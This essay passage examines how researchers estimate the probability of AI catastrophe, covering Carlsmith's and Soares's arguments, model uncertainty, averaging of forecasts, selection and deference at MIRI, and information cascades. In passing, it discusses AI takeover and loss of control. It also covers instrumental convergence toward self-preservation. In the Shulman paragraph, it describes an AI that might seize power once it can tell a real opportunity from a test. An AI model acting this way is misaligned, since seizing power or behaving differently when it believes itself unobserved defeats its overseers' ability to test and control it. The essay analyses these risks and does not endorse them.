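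Carlsmith's product also leaves out some catastrophes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that the total probability of an existential outcome is the probability of reaching it through a specified catastrophe plus the probability of reaching it without that catastrophe, such as through a gradual and permanent loss of control. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes two routes in its formula. In both, transformative AI arrives and takes over, and people then lose either because it is misaligned or because it is aligned but not corrigible. If each of the four probabilities is one half, the formula gives 19 percent, while a chain of four required steps would give 6 percent.

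Carlsmith accepted that his estimate was a lower bound because it left out some cases, such as a company deploying a dangerous system by accident or building one out of scientific curiosity. He added a percentage point or two for these cases and told Soares they made up far less than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, his total would only double to 10 percent.

### Whether survival or doom needs more to go right

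Soares also objected to which side of the question Carlsmith had divided into steps. In Carlsmith's report, catastrophe requires six things to happen, and people survive if any one of them fails. Soares thinks it is survival that has the long list of requirements. To show what such an argument looks like, he supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50, 75 and 60 percent, which leaves a 22.5 percent chance of survival. (He said these weren't his own numbers.)

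The same modest uncertainty that gave Carlsmith a low risk of doom now gives a low chance of survival. But Carlsmith replied that the result depends mainly on whether people need all three conditions to survive. They might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve the problem if it is easy. If people were sure to survive when all three conditions held and had a 30 percent chance otherwise, their overall chance would be 46 percent, twice the original figure.

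Soares gave a much longer list of what has to go right in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent. He argued that a leading organisation has to know how to use AI to stop anyone else from destroying the world, and have enough time to do it. Researchers have to see every lethal problem early enough to solve it. The organisation's managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under enormous pressure, and the team has to avoid leaking its technology. He called the argument disjunctive because failure at any of these points could be enough for ruin.

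He anticipated the objection that he was committing the same fallacy he had accused Carlsmith of. He agreed that the items are correlated, because a world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. He also agreed that some can substitute for each other, since a good enough technical solution might make good teamwork unnecessary. So he doesn't multiply their probabilities together. However many items he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

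The list illustrates his view, but his final figure depends on how likely he thinks it is that people will become much more competent about AI than they are about everything else, or that his whole picture is wrong. His main evidence on competence is the American response to Covid, including a federal ban on private testing. A commenter, titotal, pointed out that the list also omits an important premise, that an early rogue AI would succeed in defeating humanity. That premise may be true, but the calculation has to include it, and any probability below 100 percent lowers the total.

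*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), by others at MIRI, makes a similar argument about capability. It says that AI able to do science and engineering would have many separate advantages over humans, such as speed, and that any one of them would be enough for it to pull ahead quickly.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that an argument with many alternatives can make a conclusion seem too likely, just as one with many steps can make it seem too unlikely. If someone lists ten mutually exclusive routes to disaster and gives each 9 percent, the total is 90 percent. If each estimate is twice what it should be, the true total is 45 percent. People rarely add up such a list. Instead, they say the case is disjunctive and let the number of routes create an impression of near-certainty, so nobody can check the individual estimates.

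In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) describe several ways humanity might survive, estimate the probability that each fails given that the previous ones have failed, and multiply these probabilities to get the chance of doom. With four ways to survive, each 90 percent likely to fail, the chance of doom is 66 percent. But the calculation assumes that the list is complete. If it omits a fifth way with a 30 percent chance of working when the others fail, the correct figure is 46 percent.

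The framing therefore can't show who is right. Carlsmith's premises probably leave out some ways of dying, and Soares's conditions probably leave out some ways of surviving. Correcting both omissions should bring the two estimates closer together, but it gives no reason to prefer a number above 90 percent.

### What doubt about the model does to 99 percent

Anyone who works out a probability from a model also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If c is a person's confidence in the model, then:

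P(doom) = c × P(doom if the model is right) + (1 − c) × P(doom if it is wrong)

Suppose the model implies a 99 percent chance of catastrophe, and that the chance would be 20 percent if the model were wrong. To reach 95 percent overall, a person has to be 95 percent confident in the model. That is a lot of confidence to have in a theory about machines nobody has built. The required confidence is lower if catastrophe would be likely even if the model were wrong.

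| Confidence in the model | Total if the alternative is 20% | Total if the alternative is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 90% |
| 80% | 83% | 95% |
| 95% | 95% | 98% |

In the right-hand column, even someone with serious doubts about the model is close to certain of catastrophe. Soares's belief that "most of the outcome space is full of AGI ruin" belongs in this column, because he thinks a mistake about the details would usually lead to a different disaster rather than to safety.

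But he can't base the 80 percent on the model he is supposed to be doubting. If he is wrong about how goals form in training, or about how competent developers are, he also loses some of his reasons for expecting the other disasters. Most people who have considered the same arguments and rejected his model don't arrive at 80 percent. Carlsmith, who also worried that such specific visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, arrived at 8 percent.

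Soares partly answers that worry. He argues that if the early stages of someone's prediction come true and surprise most people, that person probably understood something others missed, and the later stages deserve more confidence. This is reasonable, but it justifies more confidence only once the early stages have come true. Other theories must also have failed to predict those stages, and Christiano too expected AI to become very capable.

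Doubt about one's model also counts against very low estimates. Carlsmith suggested to Soares that a person could ask how likely it is that Yudkowsky and others at MIRI are right. Someone whose own reasoning leads to 5 percent, but who sees a 10 percent chance that MIRI's model is right and that it implies 95 percent, should estimate 14 percent. Even a 1 percent chance that MIRI is right would raise Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002 percent more than ten-thousandfold. Model uncertainty therefore moves both very high and very low estimates towards the middle, and it is at least as strong an objection to 0.00002 percent as to 99 percent.

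### Whether to average with people who disagree

Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 98 percent and knows that capable colleagues put it at 30 could treat their disagreement as evidence and move towards their estimate. The view that people should generally do this is called epistemic modesty. It draws some support from Robert Aumann's 1976 proof that two perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions can't keep disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion and knows that the other knows theirs.

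Yudkowsky argued against modesty in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He doesn't deny Aumann's theorem, but he thinks it has little relevance to real people, who differ greatly in how well they reason. He thinks people should spend most of their time on the question itself and some judging how reliable they and others are, using all the available evidence. To be modest, they would have to discard much of that evidence and treat themselves as typical members of some broad group, such as people who think their own judgement is good.

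He gives the example of dreamers, who usually believe they are awake. If everyone who believed this had to ignore whatever distinguishes them from dreamers, you would have to put the chance that you are asleep right now at about a third. He also asks why modest people who don't believe in God haven't moved towards the view of most of humanity, who do. If they make an exception there, they are using their own judgement about when to defer.

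He does defer to some people. He once spent two months writing a lesson on sunk costs (the habit of sticking with something because of what one has already spent on it), although his colleague Anna Salamon wanted to try improvising one. His lesson failed, and he concluded that he should hesitate to disagree with her, especially when she had heard his reasons and still wasn't convinced. He defers similarly to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In both cases he changed his behaviour because he had seen evidence of the person's judgement, not because he assumed from the start that they were his equals.

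The method used to combine estimates can change the result a lot. In Bensinger's survey, the highest answer from MIRI was 98 percent, and the median of all answers to the same question was 30 percent. The simple average of these two numbers is 64 percent. Averaging their log-odds gives about 82 percent, because that method treats an estimate close to 100 percent as a sign of very strong evidence. If two people with these estimates had started at even odds and then seen entirely separate evidence, they should multiply their odds, which gives 95 percent. But AI safety researchers have mostly read the same arguments, so 95 percent is hard to defend here. With nine people at 30 percent and one at 98 percent, the simple average is 37 percent and the log-odds average is 41 percent.

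Research on forecasting tournaments supports averaging, since carefully combined forecasts beat almost every individual forecaster. But those tournaments mostly cover short-term questions with clear answers, so people can learn from forecasters' track records whose judgement to trust, and nobody has such a record on human extinction.

In the discussion beneath his essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis wrote that Yudkowsky's position requires experts to be wrong fairly often in ways a careful outsider could improve on, and the outsider to be able to tell reliably when this has happened. Yudkowsky's dream example shows that people can sometimes tell, but it doesn't show that they can in a dispute like this one. Someone awake has an enormous amount of evidence that a dreamer lacks, whereas Soares and Carlsmith reached opposite conclusions from much the same evidence.

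A commenter in the same discussion reported that people at MIRI, and Soares in particular, often distinguish their inside view from their all-things-considered view. Publishing the inside view lets readers average several people's figures without counting anyone twice. But a figure published this way isn't the one to act on, and readers who treat a MIRI researcher's 98 percent as final miss any adjustment the researcher may have made in private.

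The people who disagree with MIRI about AI aren't strangers, so Yudkowsky's correct point that nobody owes every stranger equal weight doesn't apply to them. Carlsmith thanked both Yudkowsky and Soares for comments on earlier stages of his report, so he had heard their reasons and still wasn't convinced. Yudkowsky learned to take that kind of disagreement seriously when it came from Salamon. Someone who starts at 98 percent and meets one such person at 30 percent can end up at 95 only by giving their own view about 96 percent of the weight in a simple average, or 80 percent in an average of log-odds. That requires good evidence that their judgement on this subject is much better than the other person's.

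## Who joins MIRI and who leaves

A MIRI researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 98 percent may have trouble finding a colleague there who puts it at 30 percent and whose estimate they could average with their own. Hiring and departures can produce this agreement even if no one at MIRI has deferred to anyone else.

### How hiring can produce agreement

Suppose that 1,000 people each study the arguments about AI risk alone. Thirty of them conclude that the chance of catastrophe is above 90 percent, and an institute devoted to preventing it hires 20 of those 30. Everyone on its staff is now above 90 percent, and each of them reached that view independently. But the staff would look the same if the arguments had convinced 900 of the 1,000 and the institute had hired 20 of those. A visitor therefore can't judge how convincing the arguments are from the staff's agreement. The visitor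 would need to know what share of the people who studied the arguments ended up that confident, which is 3 percent in this example.

Departures can hide disagreement too. If five of the 20 later lower their estimates to 50 percent and leave for AI companies, the institute can replace them from the ten people it passed over. The staff would then be unanimous again, even though a quarter of the original 20 changed their minds after working on the problem full time.

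The 3 percent doesn't show the staff are wrong. Few people can follow a difficult proof, and if judging AI risk takes similarly rare abilities, even sound arguments might convince only 30 people in 1,000. But the visitor then needs a separate reason to think the 30 are better judges than the other 970.

Selection would explain less if people had joined MIRI with low estimates and the work had convinced them. Yudkowsky fits that description, since he started out wanting to build superintelligence as quickly as possible. Soares doesn't, because he was already very pessimistic in 2014, the year he joined. MIRI can't have hired only people who were nearly certain of catastrophe, because three of the five staff in the 2021 survey answered 66 or 70 percent. But hiring people with high, less certain estimates could still explain much of the gap between MIRI and other organisations, where the median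 was 26 percent.

### People who worked with MIRI and went elsewhere

Evan Hubinger was a research fellow at MIRI before he moved to Anthropic, where he leads the Alignment Science team. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. A month later, Soares put the chance that humans won't be around in ten years at more than 50 percent. The two estimates are unusually easy to compare because the event and the deadline are nearly the same. Both figures are minimums, so Hubinger's actual estimate could be well above 10 percent, but if he believed the odds were 60 percent, he probably wouldn't describe them as over 10. He also thinks better of today's models than Harms does.

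Carl Shulman, who worked for the institute in its early years, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day. He said he might have put it at 10 percent in the 2000s, partly because he then expected people to have much more time to prepare. If he remembers correctly, the institute's early staff included someone far less worried than its founders are now.

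Shulman thinks the worst motives might develop late in training, which keeps him from being more pessimistic. Until then, an AI would be too weak to tell reliably whether an opportunity to seize power was real or a test. Researchers could use that period to build lie detectors that read a network's internal activity and to design harder tests with the AI's help. He still considers this a difficult race, because researchers might have very little time to work on a property that appears only near human-level ability.

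Paul Christiano collaborated with MIRI on mathematical logic and wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013. Ten years later he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 percent, though he warned that he gave different numbers on different days. When someone suggested that catastrophe was at least 95 percent likely if governance failed, he put the chance of a takeover at about 50 percent if nobody tried to prevent one. He said he had "very little idea" how real a problem takeover would be. Arguments that takeover was a very strong default outcome hadn't persuaded him, but he had just as little sympathy for people who were confident that the problem was easy.

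He has since become more worried about the near future. In September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, all things considered. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he said the risk of a takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1, and would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. His reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. The November figure is rougher, so he may have changed his mind less than the numbers suggest.

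Christiano now accepts something close to MIRI's conditional claim. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping it under control (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). But he thinks developers can still improve their safety work or slow down, and he hopes that AI systems will help to solve alignment as they accelerate AI research. He also thinks most humans might survive a takeover, since an AI might care a little about them for any of several reasons. In 2023 he gave an 11 percent chance that most humans would die because of a takeover, half his figure for takeover itself.

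In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases Christiano as seeing a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can. In 2023, Christiano gave about the same figure for a world that made no effort to avoid AI takeover. The two conditions aren't identical, but the similar figures suggest that he has mainly changed his mind about how soon the danger will arrive.

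Katja Grace founded AI Impacts, a forecasting project that MIRI hosted. On Grace's first day in America, in 2008, Anna Salamon told her to drop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced and said she would think about it. She later took up the subject, but she suspects that people reasoning about it are biased toward treating any force greater than zero as if it were arbitrarily strong. By that reasoning, a feedback loop must be explosive, and a regulation that wouldn't stop every dangerous project must be worthless. She called this a weak and possibly unfair guess. Someone could accept each of MIRI's mechanisms and still doubt its conclusion for this reason, because the outcome depends on how large each effect is.

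| Date | Person | Estimate | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Christiano | 22% | AI takeover | None stated |
| 2023 | Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Ten years after powerful AI |
| 2023 | Shulman | 20 to 25% | Forcible AI takeover | None stated |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | Over 10% | Human extinction | Ten years |
| September 2026 | Christiano | 4% and 15% | Irreversible loss of control | One year and three years |
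| November 2026 | Christiano | Nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | One year |

Including these people makes the range of views much wider. Yudkowsky, Soares and the five MIRI respondents of 2021 gave figures between 66 and 99.5 percent for catastrophes with no near deadline. The answers from Christiano and Shulman, who were asked about takeover, extend the range down to about 20 percent. Evidently, not everyone who knows MIRI's reasoning becomes nearly certain of catastrophe.

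These names are also a skewed sample. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent is unlikely to take a job at Anthropic or a seat on OpenAI's board, and a former employee who still agrees with MIRI doesn't get news coverage for saying so. The well-known people who left may therefore be less pessimistic than the typical person who left. Christiano's case is also weak evidence that people change their minds and leave, because he says the strongest arguments never persuaded him.

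### How changes of strategy affect the staff

Each time MIRI changed direction, most recently from research towards policy and communications, it changed who had a good reason to work there. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an essay by an outsider, attributes the latest strategy to MIRI's pessimism. Its writer was at first baffled that MIRI would try to stop AGI research altogether while expecting to fail. The strategy made sense to him once he supposed that MIRI puts the chance of doom at about 99 percent, because even a plan that will probably fail can be the best one left.

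A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at only 40 percent would think technical work has a fair chance of preventing it, and Anthropic or Google DeepMind will pay them to do that work with access to the latest models. MIRI's change of strategy would give this researcher a reason to leave and would discourage similar people from applying, even if nobody at MIRI asked for their p(doom).

But people also leave for reasons unrelated to how worried they are. MIRI's agent foundations team left in 2024, after the latest change. A mathematician who wanted to go on proving theorems had as much reason to leave if they put the chance of catastrophe at 98 percent as if they put it at 50. The same is true of the staff member who objected to the change that January. Departures narrow the range of estimates only if the people who prefer research are also less pessimistic on average. That seems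 likely, since people with more faith in research tend to have more hope of survival, but the agent foundations team may be an exception because it had spent years on a problem without solving it.

Selection of this kind could make MIRI's public statements more confident over the years without anybody there becoming more pessimistic.

### Who keeps listening to the arguments

The filtering begins long before anyone applies for a job. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years developing arguments that AI is dangerous, while no community has put the same effort into arguments against. Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, put the chance of doom at around 10 percent and thought that 70 or 80 percent within our lifetimes was probably just incorrect.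 (His estimate assumed only about a 40 percent chance that advanced power-seeking AI would be feasible by 2070. Treating that as certain, as now seems reasonable, would raise it to about 25 percent if all of his risk came from such systems.)

One of his fellow forecasters compared AI safety researchers to Christian apologists, who sincerely feel that they have answered every objection. Someone who thinks the risk is below one in a million will rarely spend years as a dissenter in the field, so the strongest case for scepticism may never get written. The forecaster noted that even Ben Garfinkel, who counted as a sceptic within the field, thought AI was a very big deal. But defenders of evolution also had ready answers to every creationist objection, and they were right. Having the better-developed arguments is therefore only weak evidence for a view, and not evidence against it.

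Sempere also points to an argument by Philip Trammell about cases with many steps. At each step some listeners find the reasoning too weak and stop listening, partly by chance. Suppose 1,000 people hear the first step of a five-step argument, and each step convinces 70 percent of those who hear it. After the first step 700 remain, then 490, 343, 240 and finally 168. Most of the people who heard the last step are believers, although the whole argument convinced only 17 percent of those who started. The believers can truthfully say that most people who have studied the question in depth agree with them. They can also say that most people who have considered each critic's objection think it is mistaken, because each critic stopped at a step that most listeners accepted.

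A commenter who found Soares's case for high risk compelling thought this mattered less than Sempere supposed. The commenter argued that people had probably put more effort into arguing against AI risk than for it, though the effort was shallower, like that of someone trying to win a casual debate or write an opinion piece. By 2023 the field was also old enough that few important considerations probably remained undiscovered, and readers could examine the arguments for themselves. The commenter saw more social pressure outside the field than inside it, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds like science fiction, and people need time and company to take it seriously.

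The point about maturity is good. The more people look for counterarguments, the less likely they are to have missed one, and Pope, Carlsmith and Christiano have all developed detailed replies to MIRI. But conceding that the opposing effort was shallower supports much of Sempere's argument. Chance also affects who finds the arguments convincing, even among people who have read everything published, so the views of those who stayed to the end still overstate how persuasive the case is.

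Sempere also distrusted how people came into the field. He quoted a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on thinking more clearly. After leaving, the co-founder alleged that the workshops were secretly meant to make people scared about AI in a particular way, and possibly to recruit them to projects like MIRI's. The commenter had attended two workshops, in 2013 and 2018, and found neither dishonest, but had heard conflicting accounts of the early years. Sempere acknowledged that he was largely reacting to attitudes he had met between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. Even an honest workshop would make selection hard to separate from persuasion, since it would attract people who were open to worrying about AI and then spend days discussing it with them.

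### Why familiarity and concern go together

If the people who know the arguments best are also the most worried, that might seem to favour MIRI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for this pattern among 111 AI experts. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10 percent responded. Two-thirds were academics and 16 percent worked in industry. About ten were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship through which Field ran the survey.

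Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea, central to MIRI's case, that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like resources and self-preservation. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of the term, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risk of catastrophe, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15 percent of those who knew that term agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

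Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. That is the persuasion explanation, in which people learn the concepts and become worried. But people who are already worried also have more reason to learn them. Suppose 20 of 100 experts start out worried, and half of them read about AI safety, compared with a tenth of the other 80. If the reading changes nobody's mind, 10 of the 18 readers will be worried, or 56 percent, compared with 10 of the 82 non-readers, or 12 percent. In this invented example, a much stronger link than Field found appears without any persuasion.

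The survey's recruitment adds to the problem. People who apply for an AI safety fellowship are usually already worried about AI and learn the vocabulary of AI safety there, so those ten or so respondents alone could have produced part of the correlation. Field also acknowledges that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

One part of his survey does separate persuasion from selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, so prior interest couldn't explain a difference between the groups. The texts included a warning about AI by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but Field found no statistically significant effect. This is only weak evidence against persuasion, since the texts took less than five minutes to read and only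 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text. Harms says that MIRI's leaders became pessimistic after years of failed attempts to solve alignment, which no short excerpt could reproduce. A better test would record what researchers believe before they begin alignment work and follow all of them for several years, including those who quit.

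## Deference to the founders

Following new researchers for several years would also show whether their estimates drift towards Yudkowsky's or Soares's after they arrive. Good arguments could cause such a drift, and so could deference, which means moving your estimate towards someone else's because they hold it, apart from their arguments. A new hire who puts the chance of catastrophe at 60 percent and gives Yudkowsky's 99 percent equal weight ends up at about 80 without learning anything new about AI. She may be right to do this, since he has thought about the subject for far longer. But her 80 percent then contains a good deal of his opinion, and anyone who counts both of them counts him twice. (Soares joined long after MIRI began, but he has led it for so many years that "founders" here includes him.)

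### How one opinion comes to look like many

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of this process in 1992. In an information cascade, people choose between two options one after another. Each has some private evidence and can see what earlier people chose, but not what evidence they had.

Suppose 21 researchers announce in turn whether an AI catastrophe is likely or unlikely. Both answers seem equally plausible at the start, and each researcher's private study of the question has a 70 percent chance of pointing to the correct one. The first two researchers' studies both point to "likely", so they each say that. The third's study points to "unlikely", but she can infer that the two earlier studies pointed to "likely". Together, the three studies give odds of 7 to 3 for "likely", so she says "likely" too.

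The fourth researcher learns nothing from the third's answer, because she would have given it whatever her study suggested. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him, so all 21 say "likely" even if the last 19 studies point the other way. If the first two researchers disagree, their answers cancel out and the third is in the same position as the first. Overall, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. It would have been wrong about 3 percent of the time if everyone had reported their own study's result and the group had gone with the majority.

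The people in this model realise that most of the answers they hear carry no information. Real people may not, and a chain of deference can then turn fairly modest evidence into near-certainty. The two studies behind the unanimous answer justify a probability of about 84 percent, but a newcomer who mistakes six of the announcements for six separate studies would arrive at 99.4 percent.

Exact numbers would help prevent this. The third researcher calculated 70 percent, but would have calculated 93 percent if her study had agreed with the others. Stating the figure would therefore have revealed her finding, which the word "likely" hides. Yudkowsky's complaints about p(doom) don't address this point in its favour.

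The model fits MIRI only in part, because Yudkowsky and Soares have published their reasons at great length and their colleagues can check them. It fits better for the evidence that Harms considers decisive, which is the many years of looking for solutions without finding any. A new colleague can see how pessimistic that experience has made people but can't easily examine the experience itself.

### How many opinions ten people are worth

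Statisticians have a simple way to discount opinions that aren't independent. If n people are equally accurate and r is the correlation between their errors, then:

Effective number of independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The result is the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the group's. Ten people whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent people (10 divided by 8.2). Adding people hardly helps once the correlation is high.

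| Correlation between errors | Ten people count as | A hundred people count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A high correlation between people's errors doesn't prove deference. If ten people each read *AGI Ruin* alone and all overlook the same flaw in it, their errors will be highly correlated, even though none of them cares what the others think. Their agreement would still be little more evidence than one person's opinion. Critics can therefore discount the agreement at MIRI without showing that anyone deferred, but they need more evidence than that agreement to accuse the staff of deferring.

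Nobody can measure r for MIRI, since that would take many forecasts with known outcomes. The formula also applies to MIRI's opponents. The 22 people from other organisations who answered Bensinger's survey had read many of the same papers and talked to many of the same colleagues, so their answers aren't 22 independent opinions either.

### "Death with Dignity" and its readers

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced MIRI's new strategy, "Death with Dignity", on LessWrong. He wrote that since survival was out of reach, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubled a tiny chance of survival would earn one bit of dignity. He thought that continuing to make an honest effort would also leave people best placed to use any unexpected good luck.

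The post mostly asserted that the chance was tiny. Yudkowsky wrote that Christiano's schemes had no chance of working in time. He thought research into the inner workings of AI would at best produce a speculative warning that managers would find reasons to ignore. He did give one general argument, that surprises usually make things harder in a field this unforgiving. He thought a plan that seemed certain to work in theory, even to him, might have a 50 percent chance in practice, and one that seemed 40 percent likely to work had no chance. Two months later he set out his technical reasons in *AGI Ruin*, which he introduced by saying he had failed several times to write a well-organised list of them.

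The date confused people, so Bensinger explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and the last answer were jokes. One reader told him that Yudkowsky had been sharing an extreme view without explaining his reasoning or how it had changed. Bensinger replied that MIRI had published long chat logs to explain both. In one of them, from November 2021, Yudkowsky had already talked about "trying to die with more dignity".

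Some readers shared the pessimism but disputed the framing. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log-odds of survival. Its only objection is that "dying with dignity" is a demotivating way to think about it. One commenter said the post had brought them to tears. Another complained that most readers would conclude that "they should just shut up" even if they thought they had a solution, because they weren't Yudkowsky.

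Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in *Success without dignity* that he hadn't heard "knockdown arguments for doom" and that luck could be enough to avoid an AI takeover. He thought people should assume that it could be unless pessimists showed otherwise.

The post may also have helped spread the habit of quoting p(doom). In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a reader calls that habit a predictable result of the discussion the post started. Yudkowsky answers that the post was about changes in log-odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". That is hard to reconcile with the post's description of doubling the chance of survival as going from 0 percent to 0 percent.

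Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, considered the reaction to Yudkowsky's post good evidence of deference. The post contained no significant new arguments, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar one by anyone else having nearly as much impact. He concluded that people were responding to Yudkowsky's beliefs as well as his reasoning. The reaction worried him enough that he wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), which lists forecasts that he thinks Yudkowsky got wrong.

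He is probably right that the same post by an unknown writer would have been ignored, but readers can pay attention to a post without believing it. When someone who has worked on a problem for two decades announces that it is hopeless, even people who don't defer to him will want to discuss it, as Karnofsky did. Some of those who became more pessimistic that April may also have been catching up on arguments in the chat logs. Nobody measured readers' estimates before and after the post, so claims about its effect on them rest on impressions.

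Daniel Kokotajlo, who was not a MIRI researcher, deferred more clearly in his 2021 review of Carlsmith's report. The published summary of his review lists an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists" among his reasons for expecting a catastrophe. Deference may explain part of the 21-point gap between his overall estimate and the product of his six probabilities, though his distrust of multiplying them may explain some of it too. Because he disclosed the deference, readers know that his estimate isn't entirely independent of the pessimists' estimates.

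All of this concerns people outside MIRI. They may defer more than the staff do, because they have had less time to work through the arguments, or less, because they don't have Yudkowsky and Soares as colleagues.

### What former MIRI researchers describe

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worked at MIRI, has written the most direct account of deferring to Yudkowsky. In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), he recalls that in 2016 he explained his work on decision theory by saying it would clarify what kinds of agents are possible, and so how people could set an AI's values. He now wishes he had said "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that", and had also said that the work seemed interesting and that he knew mathematics.

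He thinks deference led the whole field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. He doesn't think people can avoid deferring altogether, but he wants them to admit when they do it. If someone says "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X", a listener can examine Yudkowsky's case instead of arguing with a consensus. His follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, lists information cascades and the false impression that a question is settled among the dangers of deferring.

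Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, replied that Yudkowsky bore much of the responsibility, because he wrote very confidently and didn't explicitly push back when people deferred too much. Dai had disputed several of Yudkowsky's strategic judgements at the time, and thought people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on such questions first. Benson-Tilsen answered that becoming an expert on even one such question takes a career. He had told dozens of newcomers between roughly 2016 and 2019 to defer less. When Dai asked whether being paid by an organisation Yudkowsky founded had made a difference, Benson-Tilsen said he took it as "more obligation to not defer".

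Yudkowsky has greatly influenced what MIRI does. In a comment collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, he says he has sharply changed its public mission twice. But Benson-Tilsen is describing how he chose a research topic, and a person can take up decision theory on Yudkowsky's advice and still judge for themselves how likely catastrophe is. The choice may affect that judgement indirectly. Someone who spends years on the problems Yudkowsky considers central and makes little progress will have first-hand evidence that they are hard, but won't have spent that time finding out whether another approach is easier.

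Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described more pressure in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021). (CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, ran the workshops that Sempere distrusted.) She disagreed with what she called the party line on when human-level AI would arrive, and she says people made "quite a lot of effort" to convince her that it was coming soon. Someone in the community told her that if she doubted this, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging whose reasoning to trust. She later added a note that Yudkowsky himself would aggressively disagree with that reasoning.

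The remark is a plain appeal to deference, but Taylor doesn't say who made it or whether they worked at MIRI. The effort to convince her, which evidently failed, is harder to interpret, because people with good arguments also try to convince their colleagues.

Taylor also recalls that Anna Salamon, who then ran CFAR, objected when a critic caused someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor understood Salamon to mean that the community needed to agree on its leaders. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because the critic encouraged people to lower their opinions of others but not to raise them.

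Another of Taylor's memories fits the cascade model better than any of these remarks. When MIRI became secretive about its research, she and other researchers were told not to ask each other what they were working on, and to discuss their projects with an executive instead. They could still see how worried their colleagues were, but often they could no longer see the research behind it. If her account is right, MIRI unintentionally created the conditions in which people have most reason to copy each other's conclusions.

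The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied that Taylor had left out the influence of a social circle that was deeply hostile to MIRI. Yudkowsky was among those who called the omission a large oversight, and Taylor responded in *Occupational Infohazards*. The dispute was mainly about what had caused her mental health problems. It doesn't settle whether she remembered the conversations about AI correctly, but it is a reason to be cautious about her interpretation of them. A commenter who had worked for both MIRI and CFAR, and hadn't much enjoyed either job, was somewhat reassured that many employees of the two organisations were trying to work out in public what had happened.

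Benson-Tilsen's and Taylor's accounts are fairly good evidence that deference affected research topics at MIRI, and some evidence of pressure to defer about timelines, which directly affect any estimate of the chance of catastrophe by a given date. Neither describes raising an estimate of catastrophe because Yudkowsky's was high, and neither says much about the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone once somebody built it.

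### Signs of independent judgement

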